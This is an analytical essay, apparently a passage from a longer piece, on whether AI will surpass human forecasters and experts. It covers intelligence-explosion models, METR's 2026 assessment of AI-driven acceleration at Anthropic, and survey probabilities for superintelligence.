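AI caught up in forecasting later and more abruptly. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test made entirely of questions about future events, so no model could have seen the answers. Expert forecasters beat the best model. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports the results of four quarterly contests, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, between AI systems and professional forecasters from the website Metaculus. The professionals won all four, by a wider margin in the last than in the first. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

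In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear 41 percent of the time (p = 0.41). This result can't establish that they are equally accurate.

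Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with new machines. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute concedes the point and planned a fresh human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, adds that many of the questions come from prediction markets, where the forecasters can see the market price. By 11 August 2026, none of 527 entrants, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price. Some of the apparent parity between humans and machines may come from both staying close to the market price.

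On 5 September 2026 an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The questions ranged from the price of oil to the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and all had answers within about four months. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, calls such wins "more like exhibition results" in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

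Of the two contests, ForecastBench comes closer to the prediction's conditions because it combines the forecasts of many trained people, but it shows a tie, which the prediction allows. Machines came out ahead in the Metaculus Cup, but they competed against individuals of mixed ability, and two humans finished in the top four. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says that real superforecasting is a team process and that no leading AI company has accepted its invitation to a proper match. Neither contest was limited to geopolitics, and neither tested AI against a team of trained people using current tools. The prediction still stands, but it now depends on AI's progress stopping near the human level.

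AI forecasts are already much cheaper than human ones. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. This is evidence on the "cheaper" part of AI Impacts' question, but it doesn't settle the "more capable" part.

To achieve a goal, an agent also has to forecast what will happen if it acts, which a contest about next month's oil price doesn't test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the article thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

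### How much better could a forecaster be?

Skilled forecasters can already predict events considerably further ahead than other people can. In a 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. World events are evidently less chaotic than pinball, at least over those periods, since otherwise greater skill would have extended the forecasts by much less.

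In the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander tries to estimate how much forecasting skill could still improve. He uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and perfect foresight about 100. He then guesses by analogy how the best possible AI would score. It would score 56 if its advantage over the best humans were like that of prediction markets over simple statistical models, and about 85 if top forecasters are as far from perfection as top chess players are.

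Alexander converts these scores into probabilities for an event that a market gives a 50 percent chance. If the event is going to happen, the AI that scores 56 would on average give it 54 percent, and the AI that scores 85 would give it 62 percent. He calls the arithmetic rough and says it relied increasingly on help from AI.

A rise from 50 to 62 percent sounds small, but it would be worth a lot. Take 200 questions that the market puts at 50 percent, and suppose a well-calibrated forecaster can sort them into 100 that she gives 75 percent and 100 that she gives 25 percent. About 75 events in one group happen and 25 in the other. Her average credence in the 100 events that happen is

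(75 × 75% + 25 × 25%)/100 = 62.5%,

which is about the level of Alexander's strongest AI. If she bought a 50-cent ticket on each question in the likelier group, she would spend $50 and collect $75. Other traders would soon notice and the price would move, but until then a modest gain in accuracy would bring a 50 percent profit.

Daniel Reeves, whom Alexander is answering, expects much less improvement. In 2010 he and his colleagues found that prediction markets were only 3 to 6 percent better than simple statistical models at predicting sports results and box office revenue. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to make their matches unpredictable, for example by capping what teams can spend on players. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

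If Reeves is right, the limit may still be weak evidence about other fields. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that forecasting is the exception and that AI will become "wildly superhuman" at most other things. It disagrees with Hackenburg and colleagues about persuasion, doubting that AI is superhuman at it yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor have another argument that doesn't depend on either prediction. In May 2026, before the persuasion paper and the summer's forecasting results came out, they argued again in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that new abilities spread slowly. Before an ability changes the economy, companies have to build products around it, rearrange their work and satisfy regulators. These steps would slow the economic impact of even an AI that was far better than people at forecasting and persuasion.

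### Ability now, achievement later

These limits should not much reduce our credence in AI vastly more capable than humans. A machine could be superintelligent and still only draw with a child at noughts and crosses, or fail to predict the thirteenth bounce of a pinball. Limits matter for ability if they leave the best humans almost no room for improvement in many important fields. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to be true of persuasion, but the experiments on persuasion make it less likely.

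We should give vastly greater achievement a lower probability than vastly greater ability, and that probability should depend heavily on the time allowed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI will one day have vastly greater ability than the best experts. If it does, she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it will eventually achieve vastly more than they could, because it will find ways around most bottlenecks. The chance of both is then 54 percent. But she might think AI has only a 30 percent chance of achieving that much within two years of gaining the ability, since factories and trials take time and people are slow to change how they work. The chance that AI gains the ability and achieves vastly more within those two years is then 18 percent.

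## Would AI that matches humans soon go far beyond them?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that AI would not stop near the human level. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He also thought that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

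The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out in steps in *The Singularity* (2010). In simplified form, it runs:

- There will be human-level AI before long.
- If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
- If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be AI far more intelligent than any human.
- Therefore there will be AI far more intelligent than any human.

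Each premise has an exception for "defeaters", such as a war that ends research or a decision not to build the next machine. Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for the others.

The third premise depends on how much each machine improves on its designer. If every generation is 10 percent better than the last, the fiftieth is about 117 times as good as the original. But if the first gain is 10 percent, the second 5 percent, the third 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21 percent. Chalmers assumes that a more intelligent machine is proportionately better at designing intelligent machines. Good's argument needs the same assumption, though he doesn't state it when he says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

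### A model of AI that improves AI

Economists who study research have a way to make the assumption precise. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of computer chips. When *S* doubles, the same chips do twice as much. The growth rate of *S* depends on two things:

- More research effort speeds up progress. The exponent *a* measures by how much. If *a* is 1, twice the effort gives twice the rate.
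- Ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The exponent *b* measures how quickly. If *b* is 1, each doubling of *S* halves the progress that a given effort produces.

While humans do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, effort grows with *S*, because better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to

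*S*^(*a* − *b*).

If *a* is larger than *b*, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If *b* is larger, progress slows down, even though AI is still improving AI.

Suppose *a* is 1. If *b* is 0.5, each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the next doubling takes about 29 percent less time. If *b* is 1.43, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before.

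| Doubling of *S* | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.2 | 6 | 8.1 |
| Third | 3.0 | 6 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6 | 14.7 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 6 | 19.8 |
| All five | 16.9 | 30 | 59.4 |

In the column for *b* = 0.5, the times shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them have a finite sum:

6/(1 − 0.707) ≈ 20 months.

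Taken literally, the model implies that software becomes infinitely good in less than two years, which is impossible because each doubling of *S* means doing the same work with half the computation, and no program can do a researcher's work with none. The tenth doubling would also take only about eight days and the twentieth about six hours, while training a large AI system takes weeks or months. So the explosion has to end, either at the limits of what chips can do or when experiments can't go any faster. The number of doublings before then matters more than the infinite result, but we can't tell from the model whether it would be three or thirty.

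In the slow column, where *b* is 1.43, progress never stops. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about 27 years instead of about 20 months. Someone who rejects the explosion could therefore still expect software to improve that much within the 30 years that both AI Impacts and Müller and Bostrom ask about.

### Which column is the real one?

Progress speeds up if the ratio *a*/*b* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Estimates from other fields vary widely, with some above 1 and some below. Assuming *a* is 1, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) found that *b* is about 0.2 for computer chips, a ratio of about 5, and about 3.1 for the American economy as a whole, a ratio of roughly a third. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated a ratio slightly below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other kinds of software.

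For AI itself, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought considered ratios from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). With *a* at 1, a ratio of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, five doublings would take about 24 months, only modestly faster than the 30 months they would take at a constant pace. Their forecast depends at least as much on the initial speed-up, when AI takes over from human researchers, as on the ratio. They guessed that this speed-up alone would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast.

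They then ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges and a limit on how far software can improve. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A "year of progress" here means a year at recent rates, when both chips and software were improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, likewise notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months.

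Davidson and Houlden's credences are conditional on AI having fully automated AI research. A reader who gave that an 80 percent chance and accepted their figures would give 48 percent to the more modest compression and 16 percent to the larger one. Much of the spread comes from not knowing the ratio *a*/*b*, which nobody has been able to measure by watching AI do its own research at full scale.

### Thorstad's objections

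The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the case for an intelligence explosion assumes a kind of growth that rarely lasts. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest-improving part of a process limits overall progress, and that physical resources are finite. He also says that a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence and that its supporters haven't supplied it.

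His best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By the 2010s, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is evidence against the view that each improvement makes the next one easier.

Ideas can get much harder to find without preventing an explosion, provided that research effort grows faster still. Between 1971 and 2014 there was time for about 21 doublings of transistor counts. If the effort needed rose 18-fold over those doublings, it rose by about 14 percent with each one. Now suppose that chips had designed chips, with each doubling of transistors supplying twice the research effort. Each doubling would then have brought 100 percent more effort when only 14 percent more was needed to keep the pace steady. The estimate of 0.2 for *b* comes from this calculation,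 and it falls well inside the explosive range.

Thorstad could answer that the argument depends entirely on this supposition. Doubling the number of transistors is not the same as doubling the number of engineers. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, roughly linear gains in what computers achieve, such as their chess ratings. If intelligence behaves like an Elo rating, *S* might double ten times while the machine gains only a few hundred points.

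This is a good objection to treating *S* as a measure of intelligence, since a thousandfold gain in software efficiency doesn't make an AI a thousand times as intelligent. But in chess, steady gains were enough to take engines from beginner level to about 800 rating points above Carlsen. Thorstad's argument makes an explosion in ability less likely than an explosion in efficiency, and it leaves open how far linear gains would go before software reached its limits.

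### Experiments need chips

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, which takes computing power. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, they would face very long waits to run their tests. The compute-bottleneck objection is that this would slow progress, which the model represents with a lower *a*. If progress depends equally on labour and computing power, so that doubling both doubles the rate but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only √2, then *a* falls from 1 to 0.5. With *b* also at 0.5, doublings come every six months and never speed up, so the explosion in the table's first column no longer occurs.

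Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research has made a guess from which one can work out such a number. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guesses that making researchers' work four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. If the relationship is a simple power, the exponent is

ln 1.75/ln 4 ≈ 0.4.

Given that figure, progress would speed up by itself only if *b* were below 0.4. The value for chips is below 0.4, but the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range is not. However, Greenblatt was describing human staff with AI helpers, and an all-AI workforce might organise research differently.

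There are three main replies to the objection. The first is that better software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If *S* doubles, each experiment takes half the computation, so the company can run twice as many. The second is that more capable researchers waste fewer experiments, just as an expert chess player considers fewer moves than a beginner. The third is that companies are still buying chips, so the stock isn't fixed.

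The first reply fails if the experiments that matter have to be large. A method that works on a small model may not work on a big one, and the biggest models keep growing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used a decade of data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labour could substitute for computing power. When they counted all computing power, labour could substitute for it easily, which would permit an explosion. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of the leading models, labour could hardly substitute for it. The two measures lead to opposite conclusions, and data from four companies is too little to settle which is right.

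Whitfill and the economist Tom Cunningham returned to the question in July 2026 with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR's website describes as a guide to a new paper on how AI may accelerate AI research. The paper models whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. In the simple model, that happens when *a* exceeds *b*.

### From AI research to everything else

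Even a real intelligence explosion might produce machines that are superb at AI research but mediocre at law. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, starts from the same observation that today's models are best at well-specified problems, and he thinks AI research is full of those. A company can tell within hours or days whether a new method trains a better model, without needing to understand why. Trying random methods would therefore be very valuable in AI research, whereas working through random conjectures has little value for mathematicians, who want understanding.

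He adds that many past advances combined existing ideas. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, dates from 2017. Patel says the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because its main ingredient, a technique called attention, was already known. An AI that had read everything and kept working on the problem might have found it sooner.

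One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that someone has to define a measure before a machine can improve on it. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals, such as good judgement, into scores that a machine can't cheat. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) replies that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Learning methods also tend to carry over from one task to another, as the transformer did when it moved from translation to images.

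Wu also said that progress depends on data, which AI can't simply automate. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, had worked on a study that compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs, which seems to support Wu. But most of the improvement in the data came from filtering it better and generating artificial examples, and Patel points out that AI researchers do both without expertise in other fields.

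His answer is convincing for the early stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, but weaker for work that nobody can score quickly. A model that predicts legal documents perfectly has learned a lot about law but may still give a client bad advice, and the company training it may not find out for years. Patel himself says that current models are worse than humans at almost everything and can't do his video editing. He expects that AI researchers who could repeat the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 within one year would fix this. OpenAI released those models about six years apart, so his forecast falls between Davidson and Houlden's two thresholds.

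### METR inside Anthropic

For most of this debate there was no direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up its own development. In November 2026 METR published the first detailed outside assessment of one company, Anthropic, which its staff had examined from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, training records, staff surveys and figures for how much code each team produced. Anthropic refused a few requests. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment from AI companies for such work, although they give it free use of their models.

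Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can't check that evidence. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together.

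The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports the central estimate, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports how that estimate changes under other methods.

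| Way of estimating the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range when METR analysed the benchmarks in different ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace. METR had reasons to find this surprising. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the report's summary, explains that ideas get harder to find and that progress depends on computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably take a remarkable increase in something else. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated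 that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes were more important in late 2025.

The 1.9 figure may overstate the acceleration, since the comparison that includes other companies gives only 1.4. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent acceleration is Anthropic returning to a normal pace, and including other companies would reduce it. The index also covers mainly tasks with clear answers. But METR warns that the index has sometimes understated real-world effects and that some growth rates had risen again recently.

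The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models and no other change of pace. Unreleased models' scores make that reading much harder to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. The chart has too few models to distinguish a jump from an acceleration with any precision.

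### What Anthropic and its staff say

Anthropic's employees believe that AI has sped them up far more than twofold. The Indian Express reports that users of the best internal model estimate that it makes them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain that staff reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The answers came from informal polls on Slack, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

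There is good reason for the caution. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards thought it had saved them time. METR believes that AI was probably making programmers faster by early 2026, but it couldn't measure by how much (METR 2026). This was partly because lower pay had changed who took part, and partly because some programmers ran several AI agents at once, which made their time hard to record.

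Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Kwa infers a smaller increase in productivity than in code because code is only one ingredient of research. For instance, if research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code doubles the output.

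If Greenblatt's guess of 0.4 for the exponent is right, researchers who worked twice as fast would speed up progress by only about a third, and researchers who worked 12 times as fast would speed it up about 2.7 times. METR's central estimate lies between those two speedups. A 12-fold gain for individuals doesn't contradict a twofold gain for the company, though the staff may be exaggerating, or computing power may limit progress more than Greenblatt thinks.

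Anthropic's official statements were more restrained than what its employees said. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A later document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. KSL reports that METR thought the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

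The August statement and METR's estimate are closer than they appear, because METR compared Anthropic's progress with its own past, while Anthropic compared it with research without AI. If progress is now 2 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without that help would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore make progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. This calculation ignores the help that AI was already giving before October 2025, and it applies to October, when Anthropic had better models than in August.

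Anthropic also says that Claude "led" more than 26 percent of its AI research work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. One of these, in his summary, was that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". Staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

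### Why twice as fast is not yet an explosion

If AI doubles the pace of progress once and the pace then stays there, ten years would bring what would have taken twenty at the old pace. That would be enormously important and might be enough to produce superintelligence, but it would not be an intelligence explosion, which requires the improvements to keep increasing the pace.

The two cases can look the same for a while. In the model with *b* at 0.5, the growth rate doubles in about 10 months, then again in about 5, then in about 2.5. If *b* is 1.43, AI assistance might also double the rate once, by doing work that people used to do. The fifth doubling of *S* would then take about 10 months instead of 20, but still longer than the fourth. METR has measured roughly one doubling of the pace, at one company over about a year, which could have happened in either case.

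The pace of research may also have a ceiling while people remain essential. As with the ten-year drug project, if AI does half of the research instantly and people do the other half at their old speed, the pace can at most double. Progress at double speed could therefore mean either that AI has nearly exhausted the half it can do or that it is halfway through a transition to doing all of the research. In the second case, the ceiling would rise until the only limits left were chips, experiments and the supply of ideas.

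METR looked for those limits and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress in the following 12 months. This counts against the compute-bottleneck objection, at least in the short term. After the report, several forecasters moved their dates for superintelligence earlier. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, it said it was not confident in its conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding is also compatible with *b* being greater than *a*, because diminishing returns slow progress gradually and needn't show up as an obstacle.

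The time the pace takes to double again would help show which of the two worlds we are in, especially after AI starts making the most important contributions without people. If the pace doubles again in six months without a matching rise in spending on chips, *a* probably exceeds *b*. If it stays at about twice the old rate while AI's share of the work keeps growing, the bottleneck view will look much more plausible. This may be hard to measure. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

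## What probabilities do researchers and forecasters give?

After METR published its findings on Anthropic in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. AI researchers who answered surveys have been much more cautious, but most answered a different question, and most answered before 2025.

The surveys mainly asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom collected 170 answers in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016 and again in 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports on the 2016 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks a standing panel of experts and a group of superforecasters about AGI.

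Individual forecasters more often name a date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's new forecast, published five days after METR's report. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Patel (2026) also hosted Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The other figures come from three blog posts: Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The survey figures below are medians.

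| Who answered | When | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 respondents (Müller and Bostrom) | 2012–2013 | AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions within 2 or 30 years of HLMI | HLMI exists (weaker definition) | 10% (2 years), 75% (30 years) |
| Machine-learning researchers (AI Impacts) | 2016 | AI is vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 or 30 years of HLMI | HLMI exists | 10% (2 years), 50% (30 years) |
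| Machine-learning researchers (AI Impacts) | 2022 | The same, within 30 years | HLMI exists | 60% |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI by 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | 50% |
| Alexander (Astral Codex Ten) | Undated | AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields within 4 years of AGI | AGI exists | 50% |
| Redwood Research | Undated | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | None stated | A bit below 30% |
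| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |
| thezvi | November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | None stated | Under 50% |
| Christiano (Patel) | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | No slowdown | About 33% |
| Erdil (Patel) | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | None stated | About 20% |
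| Kokotajlo (Patel) | November 2026 | The same | None stated | Over 50% |

### What the surveys found

The 75 percent in the first row depends heavily on one group of respondents, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Oxford that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. This group supplied 72 of the 170 answers and gave a median of 90 percent. The median was 60 percent among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 55 percent among members of the Greek AI association, and 50 percent among the 100 most-cited AI authors. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that only 29 answers came from the most-cited authors, and that people who work on AGI may be predisposed to expect it early.

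The four group medians average about 64 percent, close to the mean answer of 62 percent. The answers were spread across most of the scale, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. They were closer together on the two-year question, where the group medians ranged from 5 to 15 percent.

AI Impacts' 2016 survey also had a median probability of 10 percent within two years, with the middle half of the answers between 1 and 25 percent. The match with Müller and Bostrom is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because AI Impacts used a more demanding definition of HLMI and asked about surpassing humans in all professions, not just most. Respondents to both surveys may also have written 10 percent simply to mean "unlikely".

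Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median probability of 80 percent that global technological progress would dramatically increase within 30 years of HLMI, and 50 percent that AI would be vastly better than humans by then. These answers are compatible because many cheap AI scientists of ordinary ability could speed up technological progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 29 percent of the researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more likely than not to be broadly correct, 21 percent thought the chances were about even, and 50 percent thought this unlikely.

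AI Impacts' more recent surveys give earlier dates for HLMI. Researchers gave it a 50 percent chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest one. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest survey, which collected usable answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

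But respondents gave a much later date when AI Impacts asked how soon machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports 2164 for the 2022 survey and 2116 for 2023, and the latest figure is 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 56-year gap between the answers suggests that few respondents had a firm date in mind.

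AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 people to take the latest survey, and about one in ten replied. It thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. The researchers also answered in 2024, before AI won gold medals in mathematics and METR measured any acceleration at Anthropic, so their answers may be a poor guide to what AI researchers believe now.

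Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent but small survey, a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 6 percent said that superintelligence already existed, 21 percent expected it in six to ten years, and 13 percent thought it might take more than 25 years. Cybernews defined superintelligence as AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts in "a wide range" of fields, which is easier to satisfy than "virtually all" of them. More than half of those polled thought that even AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

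In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. It defined AGI as AI better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and superintelligence a lower chance.

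The panel is also divided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the institute asked experts in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at around 81 percent and another quarter at around 30 percent. In 2026, OpenAI announced a proof for Navier–Stokes, one of those problems.

### The change in November 2026

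In August 2026 the AI Futures Project saw little reason to change its forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become slightly earlier and that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50 percent chance of SAR before 2029. According to thezvi, Lifland's median was about 2030.

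METR's figures implied that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The whole group now thinks AI able to take over AI research (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027.

Lifland and colleagues reached the new date by several methods:

- They extended the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line, which gave July or September 2027.
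- They extended the productivity gains that AI company staff report, which gave the middle of 2028.
- They extended Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does, which gave late 2027.
- They ran their own model many times and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of the speed-up. The median date was then February 2027. It was later if they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, because growth from that level is slower than in most of the runs.

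The dates fall within about 18 months of each other, but the methods behind them are not independent. They rely heavily on METR's report and on what Anthropic and its staff say about their own work, so if Anthropic's progress is unusual or the staff are exaggerating, several of the dates will be wrong together. The first three methods also leave out the extra speed that further automation could bring, so their dates could be too late. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. They also tried to work out why events had differed so much from their model's predictions, but came to no strong conclusion.

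Their full title says that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all", but their probabilities are less dramatic. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent, so at least one member of the group thinks it probably won't. TED-AI also falls short of superintelligence, which requires a much larger lead over the top human experts.

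Kokotajlo's own dates have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that his median for AGI was 2027 from 2022 until January 2025, then 2028 in February. His median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029 at the start of 2026, and he moved it to the middle of 2028 that April. Because these milestones differ, only the direction of the changes is informative. He revised his dates in response to evidence, as a forecaster should, but changes of a year or more within a few months also suggest that the dates could move again with the next report.

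Christiano's change is notable because he argued in 2018 against expecting a sudden leap. He can still hold that view, since a feedback loop in which each improvement speeds up the next could produce superintelligence quickly without a single jump. The systems he describes would be much better than humans at almost everything, so his one-in-three estimate is a probability of superintelligence, unlike several of the figures in the table.

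Patel has changed his mind too. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. He now expects superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, by 2030.

### Low numbers, and no numbers

Few forecasters who give low probabilities for the next year or two expect AI to stall. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Redwood Research's earlier post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of Anthropic's prediction, "powerful AI" by early 2027, at about 6 percent. The Redwood Research estimate in the table for automating AI research by the end of 2028 is a bit below 30 percent, which its author raised from about 15 percent.

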